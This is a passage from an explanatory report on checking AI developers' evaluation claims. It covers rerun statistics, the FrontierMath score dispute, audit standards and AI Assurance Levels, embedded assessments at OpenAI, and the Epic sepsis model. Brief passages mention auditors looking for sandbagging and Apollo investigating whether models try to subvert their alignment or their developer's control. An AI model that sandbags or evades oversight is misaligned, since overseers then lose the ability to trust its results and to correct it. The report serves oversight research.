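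But this is a weak test. A difference is usually called statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the second team would have to solve 39 tasks to exceed that threshold. A rerun that solved 38, or 19%, would still "agree" with the developer's 12% despite being only one percentage point below the limit. The safety conclusion can also become weaker even when the scores agree. The 95% confidence interval around 15% runs from about 10% to 20%, so it reaches the limit, whereas the interval around 12% stopped at about 17%.

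The calculation is weak because it treats the two runs as if each had drawn its own 200 tasks. Most of the 2.3 points may come from which tasks were drawn, since another sample might have been easier or harder. A rerun on the same tasks is affected by the same selection. A paired comparison makes use of this by counting only the tasks on which the two runs differ.

If *b* tasks were solved only in the rerun and *c* only in the original run, the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Tasks that both runs solved, or that both failed, add nothing to the uncertainty. All three rows below have an original score of 24 and a rerun score of 30. The last column gives the probability of a split between *b* and *c* at least as uneven as the one in that row, if each task solved in only one run was equally likely to be solved in either.

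| Solved in both runs | Only in the original | Only in the rerun | Standard error of the difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 3.4 points | 46% |
| 22 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 points | 11% |
| 24 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 points | 3% |

In the top row, the two runs solved mostly different tasks, and the paired comparison is no more precise than the simple one. In the bottom row, the rerun solved every task the original run did and six more, which is hard to attribute to chance. The second team should then look for a difference in set-up, such as a larger computing budget.

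Repeated runs by the developer would also help. Suppose they showed that the model always solves 20 of the tasks, solves another eight about half the time and never solves the rest. Its average would be 24, but it could not solve more than 28, or 14%, in any faithful rerun. A score of 15% in a rerun would then prove that something had changed. Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the developer publishes the result for each task as well as the total.

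Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with scores from its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This is evidence against large errors, but the comparison would probably have missed an inflation of two or three points, because the standard error is about 3 points for a score near 77% on 198 questions.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, on which most rival models scored about 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's own result for the released model, published on 18 April 2025, was closer to 10%.

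Chance does not explain the 15-point gap between the scores. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so if the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points.

Epoch did not take part in OpenAI's test, so it could only list likely causes: a more powerful scaffold, more computing power for each problem, or the different set of problems. The model also differed, because OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Assuming the 290 problems included nearly all of the earlier 180, o3 would have scored only about 16% on the earlier set even if all of the roughly 29 problems it solved for Epoch came from that set.

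OpenAI had given some warning. *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". The two results are therefore compatible, since OpenAI may well have measured 25% correctly on a system that customers never received. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

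Epoch's independence was in question because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation at the time, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

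Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch employee called this a mistake and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Others replied that a company could still gain by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Another comment quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, who personally believed the 25% score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

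Epoch's April test did not settle whether early access had helped OpenAI, because OpenAI could see most of the 290 problems. The low score is mild evidence that the released model had not memorised the solutions, since a model that had should have done well on Epoch's test too. A test on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen would be much better evidence.

### Other scores that did not hold

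Outsiders can settle a dispute faster when they can download the model. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best openly available model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the published version and found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model on which Shumer had built it. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private version, which did better but still fell short of the announced scores. Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, later traced part of the gap to a bug in his scoring code.

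In 2025, Meta faced questions about which version of Llama 4 it had tested. It denied reports that it had boosted the model's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Forlini writes mainly about the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when OpenAI changed some of its own published figures. She compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September with the page a day later. Astra's reported rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI also raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers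 could not buy.

Some of these changes amounted to only a few problems. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, which correspond to 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 private problems now in that tier. With so few problems, the standard error is about 6 points. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points from run to run and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available models' performance.

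The choice of harness mattered much more. OpenAI's page listed a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. An outsider who knew only the headline score and used the standard harness would have found a gap of 37 points, even though neither side had made an error.

Reproductions of academic papers also had mixed results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers accepted at the 2026 ICML conference. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers examined and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, a disagreement that a single reproduction of each would have hidden.

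### Whether outsiders have enough to work with

A second team needs detailed instructions to reproduce a test result, and developers often publish too few. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used a six-part rubric to judge whether outsiders could verify each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% passed. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and a lack of access to things a tester would need. Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

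Mahule's larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, points the same way, although it used a different scale. It rated 38.1% of 412 claims from model documentation and evaluation reports as well supported, and 26.3% of the safety claims.

The National Academies would call both studies indirect assessments, because they checked whether the necessary information was available and did not rerun the tests. A claim that fails such an assessment may still be true. For example, two Stanford researchers told Forlini that GPT-6 Astra's system card does not give the number of test items behind its hallucination rate. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a standard error and so tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

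A developer can instead give a second team the access it needs to rerun the test, a practice the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing. The testers need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult to arrange. They also need expertise in both AI systems and the risk being tested, so a test of biological risk requires a biologist. According to the Forum, these reruns often reveal errors in the original software, biased scoring, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Cost can be an obstacle, and some developers' methods and infrastructure are too sensitive to share.

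Testers may rerun a whole set of tests when the stakes are high, but the Forum says they more commonly rerun only those with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Choosing results near a threshold makes sense when the budget is limited, but it can miss the worst errors. A grader that wrongly rejects 20 correct answers could turn a true score of 22% into 12%, which looks too far below the 20% limit to need checking.

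### Errors that a rerun repeats

A faithful rerun of a test repeats any mistakes in it. The National Academies give the example of an undetected error in computer code, which produces the same wrong result each time someone runs the code.

FrontierMath had many such mistakes. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% scores for o3 predate these corrections, and rerunning the old version would not have revealed the errors. In one problem Epoch had made public, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

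Someone has to examine the individual answers to find faults like these. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and traced each apparent error to the model, the grader or the benchmark. The grader had rejected some correct answers, often because the model had written them in an equivalent mathematical form. The benchmarks had defects such as incorrect reference solutions and missing assumptions. A rerun with the same grader and reference solutions would count all three kinds of error as the model's failures.

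Faulty problems could reverse the safety conclusion in the running example. Suppose 43% of the 200 tasks were faulty, which is the error rate Epoch AI gives for FrontierMath's lower tiers, and the model could score no points on those tasks. Its 24 correct answers would then come from 114 sound tasks, for a score of 21%, which is above the developer's limit. Every faithful rerun of the full test would still give about 12%.

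## Third-party audit against stated criteria

In an audit, outsiders look in the company's records for facts that a rerun of the 200 tasks cannot show, such as when the developer set its 20% limit. They report what they find to people who cannot see those records, and state how confident they are.

### The parts of an audit

Two standards from outside AI describe what auditors do. ISO 19011, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers audits of how organisations manage themselves. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance work on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. Together, they describe an audit as having five parts.

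| Part | What it is | In the 12% example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the auditor examines | The developer's decision to release the model under its own safety policy |
| Criteria | Requirements fixed in advance | The developer sets the limit before testing, tests the version it releases, and reports every run |
| Evidence | Material that the auditor gathers and checks | The dated approval of the limit, digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions, logs of test runs |
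| Auditor | A qualified and independent party | A team that understands AI tests and had no part in designing this one |
| Conclusion | A written opinion with a level of confidence | "In our opinion, the company followed its policy in all material respects" |

An audit differs from an external review most clearly in its use of stated criteria. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judges whether an argument is convincing, and another competent reviewer might be harder to convince. Two competent auditors with the same criteria and the same records should usually reach the same answer. ISAE 3000 therefore requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers of the audit report. An auditor could use "The company sets its limit before it runs the test" as a criterion, but "The company tests its models responsibly" would first need a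 definition of responsible testing.

The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the company measures itself against the criteria and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. For example, an auditor who checks a developer's statement that it followed its safety policy is doing an attestation engagement, while one who goes through the policy line by line and decides which parts the developer followed is doing a direct engagement.

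### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000, which defines terms for checking whether products and organisations meet requirements, classifies assessors by their interest in the result. A first party provides what is being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in it, like a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. A developer's internal audit department is therefore a first party, however separate it is from the engineers.

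Much of the demand for third-party audits may come from second parties, such as a developer's business customers, insurers and investors. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects these groups to press developers for audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Few large customers have the staff to examine a model themselves, and a developer would be reluctant to open its records to every buyer, but a single independent report could serve all of them.

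The definitions don't cover every conflict of interest. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models as outside parties, but they were also competitors with an interest in the results. There is a separate dispute over whether an auditor paid by the developer is still independent.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 sets out two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion that the company complied in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The conclusion takes a negative form, typically that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the company had failed to comply.

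In the 12% example, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the policy, ask staff when they set the limit and look for contradictions in the documents. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would retrieve the dated approval, compare the fingerprints of the two model versions and examine a sample of the test logs.

An auditor's chance of catching unreported test runs depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the developer left 5% of its many runs out of its report. An auditor who picks ten runs at random and looks for each in the report has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none missing. With 59 runs, that chance falls just below 5%. After ten clean runs, a limited-assurance statement that the auditor found nothing wrong would be accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that the developer reported everything would have little evidence for that conclusion.

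A sample of the logs, however large, cannot include runs that the developer deleted before the auditor arrived. An auditor who wants to rule out deception therefore needs another source of evidence.

### What Brundage and colleagues mean by frontier AI auditing

A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives the most detailed plan for applying these ideas to AI developers. Brundage published it alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that researches audit standards and promotes their use but does not intend to conduct audits. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own standards and would benefit if auditors checked compliance with them.

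The paper defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available, and the paper's plan mainly concerns models that the developer does not let others download.

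Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence

The standards could come from the developer's own policies, the law or good industry practice. The developer's policies are the easiest to use because they already exist, but are not enough. By the paper's count, leading companies' policies fully cover information security but only partly cover the other three kinds of risk. An auditor who used only these policies could find full compliance without examining the risks they leave out.

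### Examining the whole company

The plan differs from current practice mainly by auditing the company, not only a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can be right about the part they examine but wrong about the company's overall risk, and they describe four ways this can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines a developer's best-known product and overlooks the others. Developers run many models, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A less visible service can lack protections that the company describes elsewhere. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, for example, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months.

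*Configuration drift* makes a correct audit finding out of date. A developer can leave the model unchanged but give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. An audit may also be wrong from the start if the auditor tests a configuration that customers never receive.

The remaining two concern how parts fit together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions into a long task, and a model with dangerous abilities may be safe behind strong controls. Similarly, a company may protect its public service well but leave the stored model poorly guarded, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the public safeguards.

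To avoid these errors, the lead auditor combines evidence about models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Records of how a company used its computers can reveal a large training run that it never mentioned. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, if the employee who wrote a safety document would have lost a bonus for delaying the release, the auditor has reason to check that document more closely.

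The more an audit covers, the more kinds of expertise it needs and the harder it is to set precise criteria for every part. The broad claim that a company manages its risks well is much harder to audit than the narrow claim that it set its limit before testing, though the broad claim is closer to what the public wants to know.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from 1 to 4. Each level in the table also includes the access listed for the levels below it. The feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

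| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception it could rule out | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and written statements | Most of what the company says | None | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Cherry-picked results and false accounts of practice in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
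| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs if the records of computer use are adequate | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

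At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The paper's sample conclusion is that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This is close to the negative wording used for limited assurance under ISAE 3000. The authors concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit. In accounting, for instance, an audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, while one that gives only limited assurance is called a review.

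At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. In the 12% example, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, check that the model in use matches the tested one, and compare the release decision with the written policy. It would also look for sandbagging, using the model's internal activity. An AAL-2 audit therefore includes some reproduction, and can provide some evidence about whether 24 of 200 is the right count as well as about the company's conduct.

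At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default, and the audit team sees major decisions as the company makes them. The team also monitors changes automatically, so a certificate can become invalid when the system changes. A deeply sceptical reader could still have doubts, because the company might have compromised the monitoring or colluded with others.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Auditors would test samples of hardware for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They considered it infeasible when they wrote, so their date of late 2027 is better read as a hope that depends on rapid investment.

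They estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels, all with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-2 still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor, so it would mainly protect the public against carelessness and exaggeration.

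A company could try to keep an audit shallow by withholding records. The paper proposes that auditors respond as financial auditors do, by drawing an unfavourable conclusion and reporting it if the company refuses access without adequate reason. This works only if the auditor can publish the refusal.

### Compliance reviews of a developer's own framework

A narrower kind of audit needs no new standard, because an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Most leading developers have published one, stating the tests they will run, the results that would worry them and the protections they would then add. Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues propose this kind of audit in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

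The company and reviewer must decide who does the review, which information the reviewer may use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect decisions about development and release, and when the review takes place. For each decision, Homewood and colleagues offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company can start small. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They list the drawbacks as cost, possible leaks of sensitive information and possible damage to the company's reputation.

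In the running example, the reviewer would first turn the framework into a list of separate commitments. A commitment such as "We will test each new model before release" is easy to check against dates. For a vaguer one, such as "We will use appropriate elicitation", the reviewer would have to agree on a meaning with the company or report that the commitment is too vague to assess. The reviewer would then look for evidence on each usable commitment and record whether the company met it, departed from it in a minor way or broke it. A list of vague commitments would be a useful finding even if the company had broken none of them.

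Timing also affects what a review can achieve. A reviewer who finishes before release can find a skipped test while the company can still run it. An annual review can cover more decisions and show whether a lapse was part of a pattern, but by then the public may have been using the model for months.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body first checks the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

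This third-party audit has published criteria and is far more established than anything designed for frontier AI. But its criteria concern the management system and set no limit on how well a model may perform on virology tasks, and the organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. A developer that follows an orderly process can meet the criteria even if the limit it sets is poor. The certificate is therefore some evidence about the company's practices, the last link in a safety claim, but almost none about whether a particular model is safe.

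Some newer schemes also test the AI system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls in areas such as security, with certification to a standard called AIUC-1. For AIUC-1, assessors test AI agents and retest them every quarter. Quarterly retesting addresses configuration drift better than a yearly visit would, but a change made the day after a test could still go unnoticed for three months.

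### How a company can pass with a poor test

Suppose the developer's framework requires staff to run the 200 tasks before every release, fix the limit in advance, and delay the release if the model scores 20% or more. An auditor finds that the developer approved the limit on 1 March and ran the test on 10 April. The fingerprints of the tested and released versions match. The logs contain a single full run, a recount confirms 24 correct answers, or 12%, and the right executive signed the decision. The auditor concludes with reasonable assurance that the developer complied with its framework in all material respects.

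The conclusion is correct, but the procedure that the company faithfully followed might not detect the danger. If the 200 tasks are obscure trivia about the dangerous field, a model could fail most of them and still be very good at the dangerous skill. The audit was not meant to reveal this problem, because its criteria required staff to run the test but set no standard for its quality.

A higher assurance level would not make the trivia test more informative. An AAL-4 audit of the same criteria would remove nearly all doubt that the company ran the test honestly, but an assurance level indicates how likely the auditor's answer is to be right, not whether the question was useful.

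The remedy is to include the quality of the test in the criteria. A framework might require evidence that people or models known to have the dangerous skill score well above 20%, and that elicitation specialists tried and failed to raise the new model's score. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by saying that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria, and should protect construct validity. But nobody has a reliable method for building a valid test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build. An auditor can check that a validation study exists, but has to rely on specialists to judge whether it is convincing, so the audit then depends on external review.

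### The dispute over criteria

Critics doubt that audits are worth much while the field has so few agreed criteria. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit entails. Without a standard, an auditor can limit the audit to what is easy to check, such as whether a policy exists and someone signed it. Or the auditor can rely on private judgement and call the result an audit, which gives it unearned authority.

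Desai's main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, under which leading developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai also warns that a firm might examine a narrow set of controls, report favourably on them and leave customers thinking it had endorsed the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but anyone can see the gaps in the accord.

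In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. They cite a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law included criteria, so the example counts against the idea that any agreed criteria are better than none.

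Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since it cannot audit a job that none of its members understands. Few organisations could assemble such a team for a large developer.

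Defenders accept much of this criticism. Brundage and colleagues list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems, and cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as failures of financial auditing. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less. They reply that good criteria come from practice, as auditors try a method, publish its limits and improve it. They add that a new body modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors could remove the accreditation of those who do poor work. Many industries accepted serious outside checks only after a disaster, and Brundage told Kahn that he hopes the AI industry can establish them before one.

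The defenders also argue that assurance levels prevent false credibility, because readers can see from an AAL-1 mark that the auditor mostly took the company at its word. This is a good answer for careful readers who know the scale, but the public will probably hear only that a company passed an audit. It also doesn't answer the complaint about box-ticking, since the levels grade access and trust, not the quality of the criteria. The argument from practice is stronger, but it depends on early audits being published in enough detail for others to find their faults, and on developers not settling on the least demanding auditor in the meantime.

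METR's case shows how easily people can apply the label "audit" to work that doesn't support it. In 2024, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability, and acknowledged that people were confused about whether it was an auditor. Less than two years later, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report "among the first AAL-1 audits". Three METR employees are among that paper's many authors, although it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

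The two statements are compatible if "audit" has a broad meaning in AAL-1. In that review, METR gathered some evidence of its own through its checklist and an interview, and stated how far it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But it judged the strength of an argument and did not measure Anthropic against criteria fixed in advance. By the definitions in ISO 19011 and ISAE 3000, the work is better described as an external review.

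### Whether any frontier developer has had a full audit

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have had a full audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and they rated that year's best work AAL-1. METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic used much more internal data and in that respect came closer to AAL-2, but it covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company.

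OpenAI has since begun to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The Apollo Research post *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's control. The team plans to examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

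Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

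Some of this access, particularly to internal test records, is typical of AAL-2, but the pilot's length and scope are closer to AAL-1. Its aim is to assess how well OpenAI's tests capture bad behaviour, not to decide whether the company met stated criteria. Transluce calls the pilot a first step, says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

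The scope of Apollo's work was in dispute by December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said discussions were continuing. If Meinke is right, the assessment would be open to portfolio blindness from the start, however deep the access to that one part.

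SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor hired by the December deadline could start work a month before the company has written the standards to audit against.

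## External validation on new data and in new settings

An audit can confirm that the developer ran its 200 tasks honestly, but the model may perform quite differently when other people use it for their own purposes. Checking this requires data from outside the original test. The methods for doing so are most developed in medicine, where researchers check models that estimate a patient's risk.

### How medicine validates a prediction model

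A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a condition. Researchers fit the model to the records of one group of patients by adjusting the weight of each fact until the estimates match what happened to those patients. If the match is too close, the model has picked up chance patterns in that group, an error called overfitting.

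*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to test a prediction model. In *internal validation*, researchers test it on patients from the same population it was developed on, for instance by holding back a random part of the records, to detect overfitting. In *external validation*, they test it on new patients, usually from the same place at a later time or from a different place, to see whether its accuracy carries over.

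Tasks that a careful AI tester sets aside for the final run are like the held-back records. A good score on them is internal validation, because they come from the same source as the other tasks.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

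The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it doesn't show how many cases a hospital will miss at a particular alarm setting. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated and actual risk, such as whether 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% develop sepsis.

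*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance does not explain the gap from Epic's figures.

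With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught did not receive antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US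 health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differ over the definition. A second team that reran Epic's test with Epic's data and definition would probably have confirmed the original figure. The Michigan team changed both the patients and the definition, so its study doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

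### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can retrain on its own records. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the retrained version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time, the external test broadly confirmed the developer's claim, though the sites differed a great deal.

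| Health system | AUC | Alarm setting that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's alarm setting of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. An AI developer faces the same problem if it applies a 20% limit from one test to a harder or easier one.

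Wong and colleagues also ran the original version on these patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. The poor 2021 result was therefore right for Michigan but would have misled some other hospitals. The new figures exclude sepsis cases that began in a patient's first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score those patients reliably in that hour. These were 30% of all cases at Michigan. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

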